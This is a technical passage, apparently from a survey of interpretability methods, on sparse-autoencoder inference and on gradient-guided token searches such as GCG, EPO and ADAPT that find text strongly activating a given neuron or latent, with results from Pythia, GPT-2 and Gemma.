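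Claude also assigned more of the steered texts to the intended style when the search ran on the sparse code than when it ran on the raw queries. Searches on the raw queries often produced texts that mixed styles. Autoencoders on the residual stream had no useful effect.

The classification results do not fit the explanation that sparsity separates the styles better. With prototypes built from 300 examples per style, the nearest prototype in layer 15 was the correct one 46.4 per cent of the time for raw queries but only 37.7 per cent for the sparse codes used in steering. Increasing the sparsity penalty also lowered accuracy. The sparse search may still produce better text for some other reason, but the only evidence for this comes from judgments by the same model that wrote the training examples. The method also changes many latents at once, so even a clear success would be little evidence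 of what any one of them represents.

### The amortisation gap

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas start from the encoder's code, which is only an approximation. For a given decoder, the best sparse code for an activation is the set of non-negative latent values z that minimises the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. The encoder uses one formula, trained to give roughly the right answer across many activations, rather than solving this problem for each one. This is called amortised inference, and the difference between the encoder's code and the best one is the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code every time.

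The three latents from the worked example show a limitation of standard encoders. Suppose their decoder directions equal their encoder rows and the decoder's constant vector c is zero. The activation (0.6, 0.8) is d₂, and latent 2 fires on it at 0.8. The activation (1.67, 0) is d₁ scaled by 1.67, yet latent 2 also fires on it at 0.8, because both activations have the same dot product with its encoder row.

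No other encoder row would fix this at every activation strength. Since d₂ = 1.2d₁ + d₃, a row with a positive dot product with d₂ must also have a positive dot product with d₁ or d₃. A strong enough activation along that direction will overcome any negative bias.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version for N features in M dimensions, where M is smaller than N. If one feature is present, ReLU hides any negative readings for the absent ones. But if two are present, a negative reading caused by one would lower the value of the other. An encoder can therefore be right about every single feature and every pair only if no feature changes another's reading. The table of how each feature affects each reading would then have rank N, which is impossible because every reading passes through only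 M dimensions.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) call the missing ability explaining away. Wet grass may be due to rain or a sprinkler, but if the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely. A latent that computes one fixed dot product cannot generally make this adjustment. Their proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and fixed-threshold BatchTopK encoders, but not TopK encoders, because each TopK latent's activity depends on all the others.

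Optimising the code separately for each activation lets the latents compete. One way is matching pursuit, which *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds into an autoencoder. It picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. On (1.67, 0) it picks d₁, nothing remains, and latent 2 never fires. Gradient methods instead update all the values together:

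z ← max(0, z + η(Dᵀ(x − c − Dz) − λ))

The columns of D are the decoder directions, and η and λ absorb constant factors. As one latent accounts for more of the activation, the remainder x − c − Dz shrinks, which reduces the support for other latents that overlap with that latent.

For a fixed dictionary, a good enough solver closes the amortisation gap by definition. It is harder to tell whether the new codes are closer to the model's own features. In a research note that appeared alongside Conmy and Nanda's *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind kept the decoders of trained autoencoders and replaced their encoders with an optimiser. At the same L0, the optimiser's reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions better than the encoders' did. The dictionary trained at an L0 of 99 did best, even when the optimiser had to use far fewer latents. Smith inspected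 a few latents by hand and saw no obvious change in how interpretable they were.

O'Neill and colleagues compared complete methods on GPT-2. GPT-4o wrote a description of each latent, and a second copy used the description to predict which texts would activate that latent. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for both an ordinary autoencoder and one whose codes were optimised for each input, although O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained the optimised one poorly. An encoder with one hidden layer scored 0.83 and still works in a single pass, so per-input optimisation is not the only way to overcome the limit.

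The dictionary may matter more than the encoder. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, created data with up to 10,000 known features and tested whether the codes still identified a feature when it appeared in new combinations. Optimised codes were about 97 per cent accurate with the true dictionary, but optimising the codes barely helped with a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, because many of its directions were wrong. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, text classifiers reached 95.8 per cent accuracy using optimised codes and a dictionary learned together, against 94.6 using a TopK autoencoder and 95.6 using the raw activations.

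Vafaii and colleagues report larger gains from a method that changes both inference and dictionary training. It takes ten inference steps per activation and corrects for the slow learning of rare features. With 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, its best single latent classified text with 78.9 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 77.4 per cent for both a Matryoshka autoencoder and Google's public autoencoder. The method scored 0.827 on a test of whether an intervention changes one attribute without changing others, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. A different method with repeated inference but ordinary dictionary training did worse than BatchTopK on both tests, so repeated inference alone does not explain the improvement.

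Because of this gap, a gradient search can reach a high reading that is due to interference. In the example, someone searching for latent 2 could arrive at (1.67, 0) and think the search had succeeded. Optimising a code for the final activation checks for this with little compute. If the target latent disappears from the code, other features were causing the reading.

### Activations that no text produces

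The main limit of all these searches is that they may find an activation that no text produces. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that different prompts almost surely have different hidden states, and that an algorithm called SipIt can recover a prompt from its hidden states. SipIt tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position.

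Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, use this result to study activations changed by adding a vector. They prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces such an activation. If the vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the match fails at the next. Their proofs cover random vectors and differences between average activations. Gradient ascent on a latent instead adds a multiple of the latent's encoder row, but an exact match would be just as much of a coincidence.

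A prompt might be good enough if its activations come close to the steered ones without matching them exactly. Mishra and colleagues leave that question open in theory, but they ran tests on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. SipIt recovered every original prompt from unmodified activations, but it failed at the first token whenever the activations were steered. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. They considered only prompts of the original length, so the test does not rule out a longer prompt that comes close.

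There is also evidence that artificial activations behave differently from real ones inside the model. In GPT-2, real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on later layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateaus around activations assembled from autoencoder latents. An activation that fires only one latent is an extreme case of these, so the model's response to it may be a poor guide to what the latent does in ordinary text. Searching over tokens avoids this problem because every candidate is a prompt the model could receive.

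## Gradient-guided search for text that activates a feature

Current methods keep the prompt as real tokens throughout the search and use the gradient only to suggest replacements, because optimizing the prompt's embeddings and then replacing each one with the nearest real token loses most of the activation.

### Snapping to the nearest token

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar et al., 2023) ran gradient ascent on 924 of BERT's neurons, with a single free vector as the input. After 5,000 steps, the optimized vectors activated their neurons at 42.5 on average, compared with 1.28 for the best token in BERT's vocabulary for each neuron.

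The optimized vectors lay far from any real token. Their average cosine similarity to the closest token was 0.124, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Replacing a vector with its closest token therefore preserves about 1.5 per cent of the vector's squared length (the square of the cosine). For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, some other token activated the neuron more than the closest one did.

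Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words describe a neuron poorly because they activate it to only about 3 per cent of its potential. But BERT never receives the input vectors that produce stronger activations in normal use, so those activations may have no bearing on how the neuron responds to text.

### Blending tokens

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had already seen snapping fail in a small network trained on image captions. They had more success optimizing a set of weights over the vocabulary for each position. The network then receives a weighted average of token embeddings, and the search gradually forces the weights onto one token. Their method, the Gumbel-softmax, computes the weights as

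p = softmax((log q + g) / τ)

where q is the current probability of each token, g is random noise and τ is a temperature. Leaving out the noise, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 keep those weights at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the first gets a weight of 0.98. The search starts at a high temperature, where it can explore blends, and lowers it slowly.

The optimized phrases activated their target neurons more strongly than the best phrases from the training captions. One neuron reached 48.4 on the caption phrase "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" and 64.5 on the optimized phrase "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas". Another neuron, which predicts the word "race", seemed to be about horses based on the captions, but its optimized phrase also included motorcycles.

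Bäuerle and Wexler found in *What does BERT dream of?* (2020) that the method did much worse on BERT. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the neuron, and the search often failed to get back to that sentence's activation.

Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely reasons. In one run, the best token for a position was "hands", but the search gave it almost no weight while it was still exploring blends of tokens. As the temperature fell, the search could no longer return to "hands", and only three word fragments that barely activated the neuron remained as options. In another case, a neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens closest to it in embedding space, so those tokens would not have led the search to "for". The same method reconstructed sentences fairly well from the activations of a whole layer, which suggests that the problem comes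 from maximising single neurons rather than from an implementation bug.

Researchers have continued to develop continuous methods. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) optimizes a continuous prompt but takes real tokens into account throughout the search, instead of only converting the prompt to real tokens at the end. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimizes a distribution over tokens to find a label that helps a language model predict where a feature is active, rather than a prompt that activates it.

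### The one-hot gradient

Searches over real tokens need a fast way to guess which replacements will help. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) provided one for a different task, changing single characters in text so that a classifier mislabels it.

A token can be represented as a one-hot vector x, which has a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying x by the embedding matrix gives the same embedding as looking the token up in a table, but unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient with respect to x.

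Replacing token a with token b lowers entry a by 1 and raises entry b by 1. To first order, the activation f therefore changes by

∂f/∂x_b − ∂f/∂x_a

Let g be the gradient of f with respect to the embedding at that position, and let e_a and e_b be the two tokens' embeddings. The chain rule gives ∂f/∂x_b = g · e_b, so

estimated gain = g · (e_b − e_a)

For example, suppose g is (2, −1) and the current token's embedding is (0.5, 0.5). A candidate with embedding (1.5, 0) changes the embedding by (1, −0.5), for an estimated gain of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. A candidate with embedding (0, −1) changes it by (−0.5, −1.5), for an estimated gain of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

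One forward and one backward pass give these estimates for every token at every position. A 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about 600,000 swaps, each of which would otherwise need its own forward pass.

The estimates can be badly wrong, though, because the gradient gives the slope at the current embedding and a swap jumps to a different one. Suppose the true change in activation is 2Δ₁ − Δ₂ + 2Δ₁Δ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two coordinates. The gradient at the starting point is still (2, −1), because the last term has no slope there, but the better candidate is now the one with the lower estimate:

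| Candidate | Change in embedding | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | (1, −0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, −1) | (−0.5, −1.5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A search therefore has to run the model on each promising candidate. Cardoso and colleagues measured how noisy the estimate is by sampling swaps from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens at a position. Tokens near the top of the ranking were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The ranking also placed many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, too low. It can narrow down the candidates, but picking the top-ranked token without testing it would often fail.

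### Greedy coordinate search

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) combined the estimate with this check to find prompts that make a model perform a task. The method shortlisted between 10 and 100 tokens for one position, ran the model with each, and kept the best. The resulting prompts can work well even if they mean very little to a reader. With "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" added after a film review, RoBERTa classified the review as positive or negative with 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a prompt written by hand.

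Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, considers all positions at once. They designed it for attacks on chatbots, but it can maximise any differentiable quantity, including the activation f of a neuron or latent:

1. Start with a prompt of n tokens.
2. Run the model and backpropagate from f to score every vocabulary token at every position.
3. Shortlist the k tokens with the highest scores at each position.
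4. Create a batch of candidate prompts. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on all the candidates and keep the one with the highest f.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of iterations.

The best candidate may be worse than the prompt it came from, so it makes sense to record the best prompt found so far. The search can also get stuck at a local maximum, where no single swap helps. Thompson and colleagues give the example of words that the tokenizer splits into two tokens. Changing both tokens might improve the prompt, but changing only one produces a non-word.

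The search does not favor readable text. According to Cardoso and colleagues, the prompts it produces usually mix languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) in 2024 to get more readable prompts. It adds a fluency penalty to the objective:

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ C(t)

C(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ)

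Here t is a prompt of n tokens, and p is the probability a language model gives each token given the tokens before it. C is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. Twelve-token passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with a cross-entropy below about 6 as resembling ordinary text.

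The right penalty weight λ varies between features and isn't known in advance. EPO therefore keeps several prompts, each with its own λ. The table shows how the weight changes which prompt wins, using three prompts that EPO found for a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B:

| Prompt | f | C | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting" | −0.05 | 3.75 | −0.42 | −3.80 | −37.5 |
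| "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 6.31 | 4.08 | −1.60 | −58.4 |
| "OPLE COURT) st AdditionalAttoursshinelicense CopyrightSent" | 6.71 | 11.96 | 5.51 | −5.25 | −112.9 |

The lightest penalty selects the gibberish, and the heaviest selects a readable prompt that doesn't activate the neuron at all. The best prompts for each penalty form a Pareto frontier, meaning that the search found no prompt that improves on any of them in activation without being less fluent. The user chooses from this set after the search.

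With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with 8 prompts of 12 random tokens, and assign them penalty weights evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each prompt, backpropagate from its own L_λ and shortlist the top 512 tokens at each position.
3. Create 32 children of each prompt by making one random swap from the shortlists in each child.
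4. Run the model on all 256 children. For each penalty weight, keep the child with the highest L_λ.
5. Every 30 iterations, restart: draw a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that scores best at that weight, and discard the others.
6. Stop after 300 iterations.

The same child may be selected at several weights, and Thompson and colleagues got substantially worse results when they did not allow this. A restart leaves a single prompt, so the frontier gets worse at first, but ten iterations later it is typically better at every level of fluency than before the restart. With one prompt and λ = 0, the basic algorithm reduces to Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

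A full run tests 76,800 candidates and takes about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 GPU. Thompson and colleagues did not tune the settings systematically. In their rough experience, a shorter shortlist makes the search converge faster but gives much less fluent prompts, so they suggest starting with a short one and lengthening it over time. They also found that calculating C with a larger model makes prompts easier to understand. This model can differ from the one under study if both use the same tokens.

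### What the search found in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to "for example", changing only the random starting prompts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5.

Some prompts were quite natural. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" reached an activation of 7.34 with a cross-entropy of 3.48, slightly below the average for real text. One prompt activated the neuron with the Spanish word "ejemplo". At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the top passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

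Nearly all the prompts that activated the neuron above about 5 had something to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts activated it below that level. A single EPO run that reached a maximum of 2.4 could therefore have produced an unrelated prompt, with no sign that much higher activations were possible.

Repeating the search makes this mistake less likely. If 30 per cent of runs get past the mixed range, for example, the chance that at least one of five runs does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. With ten runs, the chance is 97 per cent. The true share varies between features, so a low maximum in every run could mean either that the feature never fires strongly or that all the runs got stuck.

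The opposite mistake is to read only the strongest prompts, and more runs can't fix it. This neuron's top prompts would suggest that it detects only "example", but it also responds less strongly to other text. Failed runs get stuck in different places, so their prompts give some idea of these weaker responses, but they are a haphazard sample. Corpus passages from several activation levels are better evidence.

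A high activation doesn't guarantee a clear concept either. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 responded to words such as "nodal" and "subsystem", to list markers such as "1:", and to the word "depending", even in the prompts that activated it most. EPO found prompts that activated this neuron above 4.6, the highest activation in the dataset, but they did not make its role clearer.

Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. It found prompts that matched these directions better than anything in 100 million tokens of the Pile. The search can therefore produce a high score for a direction there is no reason to think is meaningful. When they considered only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, text from the Pile matched slightly better, so EPO's advantage on random directions came from unnatural text.

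To see which parts of a prompt matter, Thompson and colleagues replaced each token in turn with 32 alternatives from the gradient shortlist and measured how much the activation fell. If every alternative causes a large drop, the exact token is important. A neuron in layer 2 depended mostly on tokens near the end of the prompt, whereas one in layer 17 depended on earlier context. This check helps with EPO's output because a 12-token prompt often contains several tokens that contribute little.

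### Practical choices

A prompt of 10 to 12 tokens is a sensible default for features that respond to a word or short phrase. Graham and colleagues allow 10 to 100 tokens, and the longer prompts are better suited to features that depend on the topic or style of a passage. But each extra token adds another position to search. Cross-entropy limits for 12 tokens also don't carry over to longer text, which is usually more predictable per token. A very low cross-entropy can be a bad sign, since it often means that the prompt repeats one word. Graham and colleagues accept only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

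The search also needs a rule for turning the activations at different tokens into a single score. Cardoso and colleagues use the activation at the last token, so the prompt has to lead up to the point where the latent fires. Graham and colleagues use either the maximum or the mean over all tokens. The maximum suits a latent that fires on single words, and the mean suits one that stays active throughout a passage, such as a latent for French text. In models that process text from left to right, tokens after the scored position cannot affect the activation there, so under the maximum rule only the fluency penalty shapes the text after the peak.

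The best starting text is less clear. Cardoso and colleagues found that a prompt written by a language model led to higher activations than random tokens in 62 per cent of cases. But they compared only one prompt of each kind, the best and worst from an earlier test, so the general advantage may be smaller. Starting from a corpus passage that strongly activates the feature ensures that the feature is already active, but pulls the search towards a pattern the researcher already knows about. Using both random and model-written starts avoids relying on either. If the feature is inactive on the starting text, the search should maximise its pre-activation, because a threshold would block the gradient.

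EPO's penalty weights suit activations on roughly the same scale as the cross-entropy, but autoencoder latents can have much larger values. For a latent that peaks at 200, a 2 per cent rise adds 4 to the objective. At λ = 1, this offsets a cross-entropy increase of 4, which is a 55-fold fall in the typical probability of each token. Dividing the activation by a constant, so that it peaks at around 10 as the "example" neuron does, keeps the penalty large enough to affect the search.

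Restarts inside an EPO run don't replace separate runs, because each restart continues from a prompt the run has already found. Cardoso and colleagues note that EPO's population quickly fills up with minor variations of one prompt. They also found that searches from the same starting prompt ended with activations that differed by a median of 20 per cent of the highest dataset value. Five to ten independent runs are a reasonable minimum, and they take 17 to 33 minutes per feature at EPO's speed on Pythia-12B. If the strongest prompts from different runs don't share a pattern, it is worth doing more runs before writing a description of the feature.

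## How well the text search works on sparse autoencoder features

Gradient-guided search can often find text that activates a latent more strongly than the best passages in a corpus, at least in models of about 2 billion parameters. The best method depends largely on whether the text has to be readable. Rare latents are still difficult, as are latents that respond more to a text's structure than to its words.

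### Early experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma

Researchers began running Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) on autoencoder latents in 2024, about a year before ContextBench. One group used GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B, although Cardoso and colleagues list the second model as Gemma 2 2B. The first GPT-2 latent they tried responds to text about legalisation. EPO found a mostly readable prompt that activated it more strongly than anything in 3 million tokens of text. This was an easy comparison because the sample was small. Thompson and colleagues had searched 500 million tokens in their work on neurons.

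On Gemma, the optimized prompts mostly agreed with what the top corpus passages suggested. One exception was a latent that the researchers initially thought represented things being prohibited. Its optimized prompts were mostly about meetings, so the researchers concluded that their first interpretation was wrong. The prompts were their only evidence for the new interpretation.

Some prompts contained odd tokens that had little to do with the latent. Many began with word fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu". Gemma assigns these fragments a high probability at the start of a text, so the fluency penalty favoured them. The researchers fixed this by placing the standard opening of a chat message before the prompt.

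Another prompt, for a latent that responds to repeated tokens, included the fragment "shenan", which did not repeat. The search objective may be the cause. In the Gemma runs, the search maximised the dot product between the residual stream and the latent's decoder direction. That direction is the latent's output, so text can match it without making the latent fire. Maximising the encoder's pre-activation instead avoids this problem.

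### Searching for two latents at once

The same group also looked for prompts that activate two latents on the same token. Adding the two activations together makes a poor objective, because the search can raise the easier one and ignore the other. They settled on a function that rewards balance:

J = (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

where a and b are the two activations. These pairs all have the same sum but very different values of J:

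| a | b | a + b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 3,262 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5,120 |

The group also added a constant to each activation before setting negative values to zero, so that a latent slightly below zero still had a gradient.

The researchers tried this on the legalisation latent and one for Wonder Woman. EPO found a prompt in which both fired strongly on the token "Wonder", though neither reached its own maximum. EPO succeeded only with a very low fluency penalty. When they spent a few minutes trying to write such a prompt by hand, the two latents always fired on different words.

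Cardoso and colleagues used the same kind of objective with their method, ADAPT, on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, ADAPT produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", which combines magnets with the Marvel character Tony Stark. The search also succeeded when one latent responded to a specific word and the other to a broad topic. It can fail when both latents respond to specific words, because the two may not be able to activate at the same position. Cardoso and colleagues show only three successful prompts and give no success rate.

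### Results when the text must be fluent

Hand-picked examples cannot show how often a search works. ContextBench, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, includes an activation task with 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose latents that vary in how often they fire, how many words trigger them, and whether they fire on single tokens or throughout a passage. They excluded latents that fire on more than 2 per cent of tokens or fewer than 0.001 per cent. The detailed results cover only the 102 Gemma latents.

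A text counts only if its cross-entropy is between 3 and 9, and its score is the feature's highest activation on any token. Cross-entropy seems to be a reasonable measure of readability. Five people rated the fluency of 80 texts from another part of the benchmark, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with low cross-entropy. The lower limit, meant to exclude repetitive text, probably excludes some ordinary writing too. GPT-4o writes fluently, but 351 of the 612 texts it produced for this task fell outside the range.

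Graham and colleagues also developed two extensions of EPO. Both occasionally rewrite larger parts of the prompt, which can free a search that no single swap would improve:

- EPO-Assist shows GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, every 50 steps. GPT-4o looks for a pattern and writes new candidates, some of which are grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts. It does not see a description of the latent.
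- EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. Every 15 steps, it keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, plus a random quarter of the rest, and LLaDA rewrites the others. In a 36-token prompt, this replaces about 20 tokens.

Each search ran for 150 steps from each of three passages of web text. A step took about a second, so a run from one passage took a little under three minutes. LLaDA added about 5 seconds to each run and GPT-4o about 20.

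Each cell in the table shows the percentage of latents on which the row's method reached a higher activation than the column's. GCG is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the basic search without a fluency penalty. The corpus passages come from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists autoencoder latents with the passages that activate them most and automatically generated descriptions.

| | EPO | EPO-Assist | EPO-Inpainting | GCG | Corpus passages |
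|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 38 | 37 | 92 | 95 |
| EPO-Assist | 57 | – | 42 | 94 | 95 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60 | 56 | – | 92 | 97 |
| GCG | 6 | 5 | 8 | – | 69 |

All three versions of EPO clearly did better than the corpus passages. They also beat GPT-4o on at least 97 per cent of latents, even though GPT-4o worked from Neuronpedia's description and top passages. The differences between the three versions are much less certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the win rate over EPO is 50.5 to 69.6 per cent for EPO-Inpainting and 47.4 to 66.3 per cent for EPO-Assist.

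It is harder to say how much stronger the activations were. On average, prompts from EPO-Inpainting reached 3.8 times the highest activation recorded for the corpus. But one corpus passage scored 35 on the same scale, when none should score above 1. The recorded maximum must therefore be wrong for some latents, or come from a different kind of measurement. This doesn't affect the win rates, which compare activations on the same latent.

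For two latents, the search results also corrected the impression Neuronpedia gives. The top passages for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO found that famous people from the past activate it more strongly. Neuronpedia's description of the other latent was misleading, since the latent fires mostly on the number "1". GPT-4o's prompts, based on that description, barely activated the latent, while EPO, which didn't use the description, found prompts that activated it more strongly.

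### Results on raw activation

Cardoso and colleagues asked a different question with ADAPT, namely how high a search can push a latent if the text does not have to be fluent. ADAPT works as follows:

1. Start with single tokens and build longer prompts by beam search. At each step, extend the prompts with tokens that the model considers likely, and keep those that activate the latent most.
2. Run three of these beam searches separately, and carry the best prompts from each into the main search as three groups.
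3. In each of 25 rounds, choose at random between two ways of changing the prompts. One swaps in tokens from the gradient shortlist, and the other swaps in tokens that the model itself predicts at that position. Create 32 variations of each prompt.
4. Keep the two best prompts in each group. Give the remaining places to the prompts that improve most on their own group's previous best.

The beam search also inserts tokens in the middle of a prompt. ADAPT scores the activation at the last token, so if a latent fired only on "foo", a search that could only add tokens at the end would keep adding "foo". Inserting tokens lets the search improve the context before the word. The separate groups keep the prompts varied. ADAPT's fluency penalty increases gradually and has little effect early in the search. A run takes about 80 seconds on one A40 GPU.

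Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They compared it with GCG, EPO and BEAST, a beam search from research on attacking chatbots that uses no gradients. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of the latents. The table gives the percentage of latents on which each row method beat each column method, rounded to whole numbers:

| | ADAPT | GCG | EPO | BEAST |
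|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | – | 70 | 79 | 84 |
| GCG | 30 | – | 63 | 56 |
| EPO | 21 | 37 | – | 50 |
| BEAST | 13 | 44 | 50 | – |

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods tended to fail on different latents, which is a good reason to combine them. ADAPT matched or beat every other method in all six layers.

However, the comparison does not show which part of ADAPT matters most, because Cardoso and colleagues did not test it with each part removed in turn. ADAPT may also have tried more candidates than GCG. GCG tried 9,600 variations per latent, while ADAPT tried at least 8,000 in its main search, after a beam search that began with 5,000 single tokens.

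### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

EPO beat GCG on 92 per cent of latents in ContextBench, but GCG beat EPO on 63 per cent in the ADAPT tests. The tests differ mainly in what they count as success. ContextBench counts only text within a set fluency range, and GCG does not optimise for fluency. Only 124 of GCG's 306 outputs qualified, and 22 of the 102 latents had no qualifying GCG output. In the ADAPT tests, Cardoso and colleagues counted the raw activation, so EPO gained nothing from making its prompts fluent.

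The fluency window does not explain everything, though. When Graham and colleagues included text outside the window, EPO's prompts still had an average activation of 3.3 times the recorded corpus maximum, compared with 2.2 times for GCG's. The other likely reason is the number of prompts each method could work on. In ContextBench, GCG improved one prompt at a time while EPO kept eight. Cardoso and colleagues let GCG improve six prompts independently and took the best. They also gave EPO only 9,600 variations per latent, an eighth of what Thompson and colleagues used.

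The choice of score also matters. When Graham and colleagues repeated their comparison with the average activation over the whole prompt as the target, instead of the highest activation on any token, GCG beat EPO on 68 per cent of latents, even inside the fluency window.

The best method therefore depends on the aim. EPO-Inpainting has the best results so far for finding text that could plausibly occur in real use. ADAPT is the better choice for finding out how strongly a latent can fire, though nobody has compared the two methods directly.

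### How much the gradient helps

All these methods except BEAST use the gradient to decide which tokens to try. Cardoso and colleagues used 50 latents to test how well the gradient identifies useful tokens. They went back to the prompts from each stage of GCG's search and tried 128 new token swaps at each stage. Half came from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and half from the model's predictions.

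As the previous section described, the gradient was a noisy guide within its own shortlist, though it occasionally found large gains. Cardoso and colleagues then drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. The ones that raised the activation tended to have good gradient ranks, so the gradient helps narrow a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens to a shortlist. The model's predictions included many of the improvements that the gradient had ranked too low, which supports using both sources in ADAPT.

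### Whether a fluency penalty helps

A fluency penalty might lead to higher activations by keeping the search from getting stuck in gibberish, or it might make the results easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested both ideas by adding a fluency penalty to GCG.

Adding the penalty to GCG did not lead to higher activations. In tests on 50 latents, most of them difficult, with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, the heavier penalties lowered activations across the whole set. The penalty applied from the first step, so these tests don't rule out that a penalty that starts low and increases later, as ADAPT's does, could raise activations.

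To test interpretability, three people, including one author, rated prompts for those 50 latents and 10 others on which the search had done well. For each latent, they saw a written explanation, the top corpus passages and three prompts in random order, one each from plain GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT. They scored each prompt from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the corpus passages). The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

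The penalty made no clear difference to the ratings, which were much more closely related to activation. For plain GCG, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, and nearly all the prompts with higher activation than the best corpus passage were easy to interpret. The relationship was weaker below that level. ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than those from either version of GCG.

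This result has several limitations. The 50 latents came from the last three of the six layers, where activations are largest. A weight of 1 may have been too small to change the text much. The 10 extra latents all had high activations, which may have strengthened the correlation. The raters also knew what pattern to look for, so their scores measure whether a prompt contains a known concept, not whether someone could work out an unknown concept from the prompt alone. A prompt that revealed something missing from the corpus passages could not have scored a 5.

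Fluency also matters in a way that the ratings don't capture. Thompson and colleagues found that EPO activated random directions more strongly than the corpus did only when it used unnatural text, so a high activation on gibberish is weaker evidence that a direction is meaningful than a high activation on fluent text. A sensible approach is to search with little or no fluency penalty first, then check whether a fluent version of the best prompt still activates the latent.

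### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from one model with about 2 billion parameters. The newest test on a larger model is less encouraging for gradient search. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) took 64 ordinary activations from web text and ran GCG and EPO on Qwen3.6-27B to search for other text that would produce a similar activation to each.

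Both methods did worse than a search through 10 million tokens of text. The average cosine similarity with the target was 0.39 for GCG and 0.40 for EPO, compared with 0.56 for the best corpus passage. GCG beat the corpus on 20 per cent of targets and EPO on 12 per cent, even though they tried more than 76,000 candidates per target.

This is much harder than activating a single latent, because an ordinary activation combines many features and a prompt has to match the whole combination. The sparse autoencoder that De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained for that layer uses an average of 64 latents per token. The test also put the searches at a disadvantage. Each search ran from only one random starting prompt, and the final score subtracted the average activation first, which the searches had not done.

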